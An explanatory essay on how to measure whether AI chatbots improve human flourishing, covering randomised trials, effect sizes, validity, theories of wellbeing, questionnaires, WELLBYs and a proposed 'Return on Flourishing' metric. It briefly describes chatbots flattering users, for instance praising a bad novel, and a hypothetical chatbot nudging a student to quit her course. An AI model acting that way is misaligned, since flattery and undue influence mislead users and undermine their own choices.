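# How to measure whether AI systems improve human flourishing

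## What would it mean to show that an AI system benefits its users?

Human flourishing means a life going well across several areas, such as health, relationships, meaning, character and material security. Chatbots, programs built on large language models that reply in ordinary prose, are largely why researchers now study whether AI systems help people flourish. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Developers test these systems extensively, mostly for capability and safety, and track adoption and engagement. Teubner and Bremen (2026) argue that none of this establishes whether people's wellbeing (how well their lives go for them) gets better or worse.

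### Four things to keep apart

A student has to write an essay on carbon capture, a subject she knows little about. She asks a chatbot to explain the main ideas and draft two paragraphs, then edits the draft and hands it in. She is pleased with the essay, but she may have learned either a lot about carbon capture or almost nothing.

Someone who uses a chatbot to help write an essay on carbon capture could check whether it benefited her in four ways. The transcript shows what the model did, such as explaining, drafting, asking her questions or flattering her. Her rating shows whether she liked it. The essay's grade shows whether the task got done. Only the fourth, what she knows about carbon capture after she closes the chatbot, is a user outcome, meaning a change in her life, skills or state of mind.

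Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested a case very close to this one with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with access to ChatGPT and some with no AI allowed. A week later they took a test and wrote a second essay, both without help. Of the students with access, 56 percent used ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29 percent to draft text. Among those who used AI, 88 percent called it somewhat or very helpful. Graders who did not know which group each student was in rated the AI group's first essays higher. The AI group also scored higher on the later test, though by a modest and uncertain margin.

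So in that experiment all four pointed the same way. The students' own judgement would still have been a poor guide to what they had learned. Those with access to AI scored higher on the test straight after the session but rated their knowledge no higher than the others did. Those without access guessed that AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured gain was 3.9. What people like can also conflict directly with what benefits them. They may prefer flattery to truth, as Laukkonen and colleagues point out, or a fast answer to an understanding of the subject.

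### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the student knew the answers to 30 percent of a quiz before she started and 63 percent afterwards. She would have learned something from 35 minutes of reading anyway, so the chatbot didn't cause the whole gain. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot on the same afternoon, so researchers need a comparison group without the chatbot to estimate what would have happened.

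In the Middlebury study, students without AI went from 30.6 to 56.3 percent correct over the session. Access to AI added another 7.2 points. Without that comparison group, the AI group's entire rise of more than 30 points would have looked like the effect of ChatGPT.

Comparing students who choose to use a chatbot with students who don't would not show whether the chatbot helps. The groups may differ in diligence, confidence, or how badly they are struggling, and any of these could explain a gap in their scores. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets access, so that the groups are similar on average in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. In the Middlebury experiment, the two groups had mean grade averages of 3.69 and 3.67. Chance never balances groups perfectly, but statistical methods can account for the remaining differences.

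About 30 percent of the students who could use AI chose not to. The 7.2-point gain is the effect of being allowed to use it, averaged over everyone in the group, including those students, because excluding them would bring back the problem of self-selection. For students who used AI because they had access, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of 10.4 points.

Whether an AI system benefits its users also depends on what it is compared with. A chatbot may help them more than a web search would but less than a good tutor would.

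### How large, and how certain

A gain of 7.2 points on one quiz is hard to set beside a gain of half a point on a ten-point loneliness scale. Researchers get round this with an effect size, which here means the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. The SD measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average:

effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ SD

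Contractor and Reyes report an effect of 0.28 standard deviations (SD) on the test taken straight after the session. This implies that scores in the comparison group had an SD of about 26 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. For comparison, they cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes.

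It helps to look at effect sizes in both points and standard deviations (SDs), because the two can change by different amounts. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. It had shrunk by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in SDs, because scores on the second test were less spread out. The second test also had ten questions, compared with five on the first, and longer tests tend to be less noisy.

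Any such figure is an estimate, since a different set of students would have produced a slightly different one. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. The week-later test had a p-value of 0.068, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur 6.8 percent of the time. This implies a 95 percent interval from just below zero to about 8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no lasting gain to a gain twice the size of the estimate.

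Pooling studies narrows the range. Across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average effect of 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The interval excludes zero, but the average covers different tools and learners, so any one tool could still have no effect or do harm.

### Proxies and validity

A proxy is something easy to measure that researchers use in place of the thing they care about. An essay grade, for example, is a proxy for learning. It worked fairly well when students had to understand a subject to write a good essay about it. Chatbots make it less reliable because they can raise a student's grade without the student learning anything.

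In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Fan, Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 117 university students to revise an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, a checklist tool or no extra help. Essays in the ChatGPT group improved by about 2 points more than essays in the group without help (95 percent interval 0.1 to 3.9). The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in knowledge gained or in how well students could apply it elsewhere, though with about 30 people per group the study could easily have missed a modest gain in knowledge. They also noticed some students pasting in ChatGPT's sentences to satisfy the scoring rubric. Someone who looked only at the grades would have been misled about how much the students had learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help raised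 performance at the time but lowered it once the help was gone.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks validity down into questions that can be checked. Does the test cover everything it is meant to measure, or only the easy part? Does the score predict something outside the test? Does it correlate with measures of related things but not unrelated ones?

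A test can be perfectly repeatable and still fail on all of these, just as a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning and be no use for measuring height. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models.

The standard applies to measurements of people as much as to measurements of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names two ways a trial can fall short. The outcome may cover only the part of performance that AI makes easier, or AI may raise scores by producing fluent or wordy text. In either case, higher scores are not credible evidence that people have become more capable. Five multiple-choice questions also capture little of what a student understands about gene editing, which is one reason Contractor and Reyes also collected unaided essays.

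AI testing has a weak record on validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 53.4 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed came with a justification for why they validly measure something important. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that, in some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

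### What a validated protocol would be

A validated protocol for beneficial behaviour would have three parts: a specified behaviour, a repeatable test for it, and evidence that it causes a better outcome for people. For the essay-writing student, the behaviour might be that the chatbot asks for her own attempt before it drafts anything. The test might count how often the chatbot asks first across several hundred conversations in which a student requests an essay. The evidence would come from a trial that gave some students a chatbot with the behaviour and others the same chatbot without it, and later examined both groups without the chatbot's help.

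The hardest part is showing which of an AI system's behaviours caused the benefit. The Middlebury experiment cannot show this, because the researchers randomised access to ChatGPT as a whole. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that come closer, because they randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores.

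No standards body appears to have a standard called "validated protocol for beneficial behaviour". The closest is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' IEEE 7010-2020, which IEEE (2020) lists as active. It is a "recommended practice", so it advises organisations but sets no requirements. The paper *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020) describes how an organisation consults the people its system may affect, picks wellbeing indicators in areas such as health, work and community, and collects data at the start and then over time. This process is valuable, but its data record changes without showing what caused them. It also assesses a whole product, whereas a protocol would assess one behaviour. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* is meant to extend this work, in part by preparing proposals for future standards.

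In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, asks for a precise definition of a pass, automated graders that researchers have checked against human experts, and enough published detail for outsiders to reproduce the result. It also asks designers to cite evidence for why the behaviour being tested matters, but not to show that people fare better when a model passes. When it announced the grants that accompany this guidance, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry is still working towards clear standards for how models should behave in conversations about wellbeing.

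### Why the absence of harm is not enough

Much of the testing that developers already do is for harm, and passing those tests doesn't show that a system benefits its users. A chatbot that refused every request would pass any test for harmful answers but help nobody. Laukkonen and colleagues call this problem "floor without ceiling" because safety work defines what a model must not do but leaves open what a good one would do. They reasonably explain that the field began with the floor because people can agree on what a model should not do without first agreeing on what a good life is.

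Even a harmless chatbot can leave a student worse off if it takes up time she would have spent on something better for her, such as working with a teacher, reading a book or seeing a friend. Reading the transcript won't reveal this loss, but a comparison group can. A study that finds no harm may also have been too small to detect it, so the confidence interval matters as much for that result as it does for a finding of large benefits.

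### From the cheapest evidence to the strongest

Behaviour tests cost the least because they need no human participants. One language model plays the user, and another (the judge model) scores the transcript. These tests show only what the tested model did. Even MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which offers over 800 measures of this kind, describes them as proxies.

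Usage records and ratings cost a chatbot's operator very little to collect and involve real people, but they mostly show whether people liked the chatbot and finished their tasks. Surveys can ask about outcomes such as loneliness or satisfaction with life, but they are prone to self-selection, since heavy users may have been lonelier than light users before they started using the chatbot.

Randomised trials remove that problem but are harder to run. Researchers have to recruit people and then give some of them a system and withhold it from others, or pay existing users to stop for a while (a deactivation trial). This gets harder as the follow-up gets longer. A week was long enough to test whether Middlebury students remembered something about carbon capture, but far too short to show how years of chatbot use affect someone's ability to write.

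The strongest evidence would come from a series of trials that varied the AI's behaviour and found that models with higher scores on the behaviour test left people better off. The score would then be a surrogate, meaning a proxy that trials have shown to predict changes in the outcome when it is changed. Laukkonen and colleagues want short-term markers of this kind, such as a shift in a user's sense of autonomy or competence, because long studies are slow and hard to run. Those markers will remain unvalidated proxies until the trials are done. After that, developers could use the cheaper behaviour test with some reason to trust it.

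## How can flourishing be defined, and who should decide?

A trial can only show whether people did better on the outcomes its designers chose to measure. Measuring whether an AI system leaves people better off therefore requires first deciding what "better off" means, which philosophers have debated for more than two thousand years. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), by the Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit research group, begins by distinguishing wellbeing, which consists of whatever is good for a person in itself, from things like wealth, which are good only because they lead to other things.

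The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into three groups, based on happiness, the fulfilment of desires, or a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Economists and psychologists have since added their own.

An invented case helps show where these accounts disagree. Nadia works days in a pharmacy and studies at night for a pharmacy degree, which she has wanted since childhood. She is exhausted and tells a chatbot so most evenings. Its replies are kind and usually suggest that she rest. After three months she drops the course, which she would not have done without those conversations. She now sleeps well, feels calm and pays no fees, but she thinks she has given up the thing she most wanted.

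### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who made this view the basis of utilitarianism, wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. The last two matter to someone choosing between future pleasures, but once a pleasure is over, only its intensity and duration are left to measure.

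An evaluator who agreed with Bentham would ask people many times a day how they feel, then add up the answers, giving longer-lasting feelings more weight. Nadia's calm evenings would count in the chatbot's favour, and her lost ambition would count against it only to the extent that it made her feel bad.

Enjoyable experiences don't seem to have any particular feeling in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the examples of eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo. Parfit thinks that pleasures share only the fact that people want them while they are having them. On this view, an evaluator should record whether people want the experiences they are having. Late in his life, Sigmund Freud turned down painkillers because he would rather think clearly in pain than feel pleasantly muddled. He would have scored very low on a mood questionnaire,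 even though he was in the state he preferred.

A more serious objection comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine gives you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, and you never find out that none of it is real. If pleasure were all that mattered, you should plug in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things as well as to have the experience of doing them.

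A chatbot can create a mild version of the experience machine by telling a bad novelist that her book is brilliant. She enjoys believing that she has written well, and a hedonist has to count all of that pleasure as good for her, at least until she finds out. But hedonists can reply that people are happier when they value real achievement for its own sake, which would explain why the machine seems unappealing even if pleasure is the only thing that is good for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia article warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the thought experiment.

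### Satisfied desires

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Parfit imagines having a strong wish not to be deceived. If people deceive him and he never notices, a desire theorist thinks his life has gone worse, but a hedonist doesn't, because his experiences are unchanged. An evaluator would have to check whether he was deceived, because asking him how he feels, or even whether he got his wish, would give the wrong answer.

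Economists favoured desire theories partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings. If people choose what they want, and getting what they want makes their lives go well, then heavy use of a chatbot is evidence that it benefits them.

An example from Parfit shows the problem with defining wellbeing as the sum of satisfied desires, weighted by their strength. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. It gives no pleasure, but every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will suffer if you don't get one within the hour. You will always have enough of the drug to satisfy this desire. By this definition, the injection would do you a great deal of good, but almost nobody would want it. Parfit concludes that a desire theorist should look at what people want for their lives as a whole, or for large parts of them. He calls these desires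 global, and your desire not to be an addict is one of them.

If Parfit is right, evaluators learn very little from counting the requests a chatbot fulfils. They should ask people what they want their lives to be like and find out later whether it has happened. On his view, the chatbot has probably left Nadia worse off, even though it did what she asked every evening.

But global desires can be uninformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a young monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. He is offered work outside as a cook or gardener but chooses to stay, with no idea what those other lives would be like. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. This view can still give odd results. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. A desire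 theorist has to accept that counting grass is the best life for her, or else find something wrong with her desire.

Most social scientists who measure wellbeing ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The working paper *Life satisfaction theories* argues that treating the answer as a person's wellbeing amounts to a global desire theory. That seems right about the question's purpose, but the answer depends on what the person believes. For example, a novelist who believed flattery about her work would report that her life was going very well.

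### Lists of goods, and what people are able to do

Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his bad things include deception and manipulation. An evaluator would measure each item separately, using tests and observation as well as questionnaires. The grass-counter would score badly on developing her abilities, however contented she was.

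Perfectionists explain what belongs on the list by asking what it means for a human being to develop fully. Laukkonen and colleagues treat this as a fourth kind of theory, centred on virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. They decline to choose among the four, and describe how virtues can help people reach meaningful goals, which then bring satisfaction and happiness. That can happen, but Nadia gained calm by giving up a goal, so an evaluator would still need to know how much each was worth.

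Critics call objective lists elitist because such lists imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. One answer is a hybrid theory, in which knowledge or friendship benefits someone only if she wants or enjoys it.

In his lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) asked what a society that cares about equality should make equal, and argued that neither resources nor happiness was the right answer. A disabled person may need far more money than others to get around, so giving everyone the same income leaves her with less freedom of movement. She may still be as happy as anyone because she has a cheerful temperament or has learned to expect little, so comparing happiness would miss her disadvantage. Sen proposed looking at basic capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do.

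The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* calls the second of these problems "adaptive preferences". Very sick people, for example, may sincerely say their health is fine. Here the capability approach conflicts with accounts of wellbeing based on pleasure or desire. A woman who has stopped wanting an education because she could never have one may be content and have no unmet wish, but she still cannot read.

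Sen distinguishes a functioning, something a person does or is, from a capability, the real opportunity to do or be it. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. An evaluator would therefore have to ask about options people don't use. On Sen's view, the Middlebury students who chose not to use ChatGPT may still have gained something from being able to use it. The same access can be much less useful to someone who reads poorly or whose language the model handles badly.

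The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with other people, play, practical reason (being able to form and reflect on a plan for one's own life), and control over one's political and material surroundings. Sen has resisted fixing such a list and thinks the people affected should decide what belongs on it through public discussion.

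### Three psychological needs

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, which makes testable predictions about what people need to be motivated and mentally healthy. They name three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy here means that a person endorses what she is doing, so someone who gladly relies on a friend's advice can be fully autonomous. Competence is the sense of being effective, and relatedness is the sense of caring for others and having them care for you.

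Parfit's addict satisfies his strongest desire every morning but does not endorse it, so he would score badly on autonomy. Nadia's result would be mixed, because she may have felt both competent and trapped while she was studying.

The short-term markers that Laukkonen and colleagues want come from this theory. A researcher can ask people about the three needs the same day, but the questionnaires measure how competent people feel, which may differ from what they can do. The Middlebury students' ratings of their own knowledge did not reflect what they had gained. The reverse error, feeling capable while losing a skill, would be worse, and these questions alone would not reveal it.

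### How the accounts become questionnaires

Researchers have turned most of these ideas into short questionnaires with fixed wording and scoring.

| Instrument | Subject | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | Life as a whole, from the worst possible to the best possible | "On which step of the ladder would you say you personally feel you stand?" | One answer, 0 to 10 |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Life compared with the person's own standards | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." | Five items from 1 to 7, total 5 to 35 |
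| WHO-5 | Mood, energy and interest over the past two weeks | "I have felt calm and relaxed." | Five items from 0 to 5, total multiplied by 4 to give 0 to 100 |
| VanderWeele's flourishing measure | Six domains of life | "I understand my purpose in life." | Twelve items from 0 to 10, averaged |
| Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale | Autonomy, competence and relatedness | "I feel confident that I can do things well." | 24 items from 1 to 5, scored by need |

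The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, is closest to hedonism, although it also includes an item on whether daily life has been interesting. The ladder and the Satisfaction With Life Scale are closest to a global desire theory, because people judge their lives by their own standards. None of the five measures capabilities well. Health economists have a separate questionnaire for capabilities, the ICECAP-A, which covers what people are able to do and have.

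The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele designed his measure as something like an objective list, with two questions for each domain:

- Happiness and life satisfaction: how satisfied people are with life, and how happy they usually feel.
- Physical and mental health: a rating of each.
- Meaning and purpose: whether what they do is worthwhile, and whether they understand their purpose.
- Character and virtue: whether they act to promote good even when it is difficult, and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later.
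- Close relationships: whether they are content with their relationships, and whether these are as satisfying as they would want.
- Financial and material security: how often they worry about monthly expenses, and about safety, food or housing.

VanderWeele treats the first five domains as valuable in themselves and financial security as a means of sustaining them. The measure is as broad as an objective list, but it relies entirely on self-reports, so someone with poor character who believed it was good would score well on character.

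Nadia filled in the WHO-5 while she was studying and again two months after she left. Her answers on feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested were 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3 the first time, and 3, 4, 3, 3 and 3 the second. Multiplying the totals of 10 and 16 by 4 gives scores of 40 and 64. Clinicians often treat a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression, so her score went from worrying to fairly good.

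She filled in the Satisfaction With Life Scale on the same two days, rating her agreement with five statements: that her life is close to her ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that she is satisfied with it, that she has got the important things she wants, and that she would change almost nothing if she lived it over. Her ratings went from 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5 to 3, 5, 4, 3 and 4. Her total fell from 23 to 19, or from "slightly satisfied" to "slightly dissatisfied" in the scale's usual bands.

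Even with no measurement error, the two instruments would give opposite results on whether leaving the course was good for her. A researcher who chose the WHO-5 would report that the chatbot helped, and one who chose the Satisfaction With Life Scale would report that it did harm. This is a good reason to require researchers to name their main outcome before they see any results.

### A profile, an average or a single currency

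A researcher who doesn't want to choose one outcome can measure several, but then has to decide how to combine them. Here are Nadia's scores on VanderWeele's measure.

| Domain | While studying | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Physical and mental health | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Meaning and purpose | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Character and virtue | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Close relationships | 6.0 | 6.0 |
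| Average of these five | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Financial and material security | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of all six | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The full set of domain scores, called a profile, shows that Nadia gained health and lost meaning, but ranking the two situations requires a view about how much each matters. The average of the five scores is the same in both situations because her scores after leaving are the same five numbers in a different order. Any formula that treats the domains alike will therefore give the same answer both times. That includes the geometric mean used by some researchers, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that one very low score pulls the result down sharply.

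Adding financial security turns the tie into a small improvement. The choice to add it is more than technical, because it determines whether the chatbot gets credit for saving her the fees.

A third option is to convert everything into one currency. The WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year:

WELLBYs gained = (life satisfaction with the system − life satisfaction without it) × years × number of people

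If a coaching chatbot raised the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.1 points for six months, it would produce 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 500 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance recommends valuing each at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, so the benefit would be worth about £6.5 million. An official could compare that with the chatbot's cost, or with what the same money would achieve if spent on therapy.

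That comparison is the WELLBY's great advantage, but it depends on the strong assumptions that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same for everyone. Anything that doesn't change a person's answer to the life satisfaction question is not counted. Nadia's answer fell from 7 to 6 while her usual happiness rose from 5 to 6, which is why the first row of the table did not change. If the fall lasted three years, she would lose three WELLBYs, and that figure would not show that her health had improved.

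*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) criticises WELLBYs on similar grounds, arguing that a summary score can hide a serious loss in one part of a person's life.

### Testing the "return on flourishing"

Their alternative is called Return on Flourishing, or RoF. Ruan and Teubner belong to Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and Bremen works for the consultancy WTW. They want firms and governments to use RoF alongside financial return when they decide whether to adopt an AI system. It has a short formula:

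RoF = (F after − F before) ÷ C

Here C is the resources invested and F is flourishing, a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. The weights add up to 1.

As written, the formula leaves out the comparison group. Suppose a firm spends £3 million on an AI system and its workers' average F rises from 6.0 to 6.3 over the year. RoF is then a positive 0.1 points per million pounds. But if F rose from 6.0 to 6.4 in similar offices without the system, perhaps because everyone had a pay rise, the system reduced flourishing by 0.1 points. Ruan and colleagues write repeatedly that RoF should measure change against what would have happened otherwise, so the mistake is in the formula rather than their aim. Replacing "F before" with an estimate of what F would have been without the system would correct it.

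The weights are harder to choose. Suppose an AI system raises financial wellbeing by 1 point, lowers relational wellbeing by 0.8 and changes nothing else. F rises by about 0.03 if the weights are equal, but falls by 0.1 if financial wellbeing has a weight of 0.1 and relational wellbeing has a weight of 0.25. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no empirically calibrated weights, but better data alone could not settle the choice, because the weights express how much each part of life matters.

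Dividing by cost also causes problems. A reminder email that costs £100 and raises F by 0.001 has twenty times the RoF of a £1 million programme that raises it by 0.5 for the same people. When F falls, the more expensive of two equally harmful systems gets the less negative score. A ratio is useful for spreading a fixed budget over many small projects, but it is a poor guide to whether one system benefits the people who use it.

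Ruan and colleagues don't rely on the ratio alone. They would approve an AI system for wider use only if it also met these conditions:

- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

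These rules are the best part of the proposal. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs, office by office over twelve months. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. Under the rules, the company has to redesign the system before expanding it. The example never calculates an RoF, and doesn't need to, because the losses in particular dimensions are enough to require a redesign.

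Measurement would still be difficult. Planetary wellbeing is hardly a property of an individual worker, and no plausible trial of a chatbot could detect a change in it. The paper also suggests using administrative records, since surveys are slow and costly, but it warns that a rise in sickness absence could mean either worse health or easier access to leave. Nobody has yet run a field trial of RoF, and Ruan and colleagues say it is not ready to be used as a reward for training AI systems.

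### Do people in different countries flourish differently?

Someone has to choose the dimensions, weights and thresholds, and even closely related groups choose differently. VanderWeele's six domains include character, but the six in RoF do not, although he and Teubner have worked together on flourishing and AI. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a behaviour test, has a dimension for faith.

The best evidence on how well a definition of flourishing applies across countries comes from the Global Flourishing Study, which follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. In its first results, which VanderWeele and colleagues published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average across domains and Japan had the lowest. Several rich countries scored better on financial security and overall life evaluation than on meaning and relationships. An evaluator who used only the Cantril ladder,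 which measures overall life evaluation, would therefore rank countries quite differently from one who asked about purpose.

Some patterns were much more widespread. Laukkonen and colleagues point to the importance of social connection and childhood experiences. Ruan and colleagues go further and take the study to show that nearly everyone, in every culture studied, values the six domains. That is a reasonable starting point for choosing what to measure, but respondents mainly reported how they were doing, which is weaker evidence of what they value. Their answers also can't show how much meaning a person in Jakarta or Osaka would give up for better health.

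Differences in average scores between countries also need careful interpretation. People in one place may avoid the ends of a scale or consider it boastful to call themselves happy, and a translated question may not mean the same thing. A randomised trial within one country largely avoids this problem because both groups share the same answering habits. The problem returns when a developer assumes a gain found in American users will appear everywhere.

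### The objection from paternalism

A researcher can measure people's flourishing with a questionnaire without interfering in their lives. But when a developer trains a chatbot to raise the questionnaire scores, the chatbot influences users towards somebody else's idea of what is good for them. This raises a worry about paternalism, which means interfering with a person for their own good without their agreement. The worry is especially serious when one company's default settings reach hundreds of millions of people who may never learn what those settings are.

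Having a theory of wellbeing does not commit anyone to paternalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a person can believe that some lives are much better than others and that nobody may push people into them. An objective list of goods can include autonomy, in which case running someone's life for her takes away one of those goods.

Laukkonen and colleagues take the objection seriously and respond that users should set their own goals. A person could authorise an AI system to help her act on her long-term aims, much as a patient asks a doctor for guidance but keeps the final choice. Someone else could choose a system that only follows instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues care most about who makes the decision, so they don't consider guidance towards a goal an imposition if the user set that goal.

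The paper also proposes dividing authority among many centres of oversight. Citizens chosen by lot could help write the principles a model follows. An education charity could sell a package that sets how a model behaves with home-schooled children, and online communities could set rules for AI systems in their own spaces. People who disliked one arrangement could switch to another. Several of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and the proposal would reduce such companies' control over their models' values.

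A few experiments suggest that parts of this are feasible. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic to gather principles from about 1,000 people chosen to represent the population, and Anthropic trained a model on them. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the model showed less social bias and performed as well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people and changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, but it rejected some of the public's proposals as too risky. Both projects gave the public some influence over the models, but the companies made the final decisions, and neither project tested whether the models were better for people's lives.

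Laukkonen and colleagues also claim that any central attempt to define the good life inevitably becomes paternalistic or authoritarian. This seems too strong, since schools and public health services pursue goals that governments set for everyone, and many of them leave people considerable freedom. Decentralisation doesn't eliminate paternalism either. A parent who buys the homeschooling package sets goals that the child has to live with, and an employee whose company picks the settings may find it hard to leave.

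### When a person's wishes conflict

Letting users set their own goals works best when they know what they want and keep wanting it. Suppose that in January Nadia tells the chatbot she will be tempted to give up and asks it to keep her from quitting the course. Late one night in March, she asks it to help her write an email withdrawing. Both goals are her own, so letting her set the goal doesn't settle which request the chatbot should follow.

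Parfit's account of global desires appears to favour Nadia's January wish to finish the degree, because that wish concerns her life as a whole, while the email may come from one bad night. But in his addiction example you prefer not to be an addict both before and after the injection, whereas Nadia's view of her whole life may have changed. By March she knows what the course is like, which she didn't in January, so her earlier wish may have been as poorly informed as the monk's wish to stay in the monastery.

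Laukkonen and colleagues would like AI systems to sometimes resist what a user says she wants, for the sake of her long-term flourishing, when her immediate preferences conflict with long-term goals she has stated. But they don't provide a rule for telling a passing impulse from a real change of mind. They also suggest that a shift from impulsive to reflective desires could be an early sign of flourishing, but somebody has to decide which desires are reflective. If the developer uses its own judge model to classify them, the developer's view of a good life will influence the scores.

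A sensible compromise might be for the chatbot to remind Nadia once of what she asked for in January, suggest she wait until morning, and then write the email if she still wants it. She would still make the decision. This leaves open how many reminders are too many and what to do when waiting could do harm, and a reminder from something she talks to every evening may influence her strongly.

That influence also makes it hard to judge the result by asking her afterwards. Parfit describes choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, and being glad of whichever he chose. Nadia might likewise come to approve of leaving if the chatbot had gently helped her leave, and of staying if it had pressed her to continue. Parfit would compare how strongly she would prefer each life if she were living it. A trial can approximate that comparison with two groups.

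Before a trial starts, researchers could record what participants want for their lives. They could then randomly assign each participant either a chatbot that holds users to their earlier plans or one that follows their latest request. Later they would ask both groups whether they had got what they first wanted, what they want now and how their lives are going. They would also measure outcomes chosen in advance, such as health and unaided skill, that do not depend on anyone's approval. If both groups were equally pleased with how things had gone, the researchers would have to rely on those outcomes to compare the chatbots.

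## How small a change can wellbeing measures detect?

Nadia's WHO-5 score rose from 40 to 64 after she left her course, but part of the rise could be chance. She might have filled in the first form after a terrible shift and the second on a sunny day off. Before researchers attribute a change in someone's answers to a chatbot, they need to know how much those answers vary when nothing important has happened.

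### Reliability and sensitivity to change

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. Researchers often estimate it by giving people the same questionnaire twice, before their lives have had time to change much, and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

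*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) puts the reliability of a single life satisfaction question at roughly 0.67 to 0.75, so between a quarter and a third of the variation in answers is noise. In one study Lucas describes, people answered the question at the start and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62.

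Longer questionnaires tend to detect smaller changes because errors on different items partly cancel out. The Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-being Scale (WEMWBS) has 14 items and is scored from 14 to 70. *Evaluating the responsiveness of the Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (WEMWBS)* (Maheswaran, Weich and colleagues, 2012) cites retest reliabilities of 0.83 for adults and 0.66 for adolescents.

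Reliability also gives the typical error in one person's score, called the standard error of measurement (SEM):

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Among 1,071 parents on parenting courses, the standard deviation was 10.4 and the reliability 0.926, which gives a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 2.8 points. A change in a parent's score includes the errors from two questionnaires, and those errors alone would produce a change of more than 2.77 SEMs, or about 8 points, less than 5 percent of the time. Maheswaran and colleagues suggest that a change of 3 points could also count as important, but the score of a parent whose wellbeing had stayed the same would move at least that far, up or down, nearly half the time.

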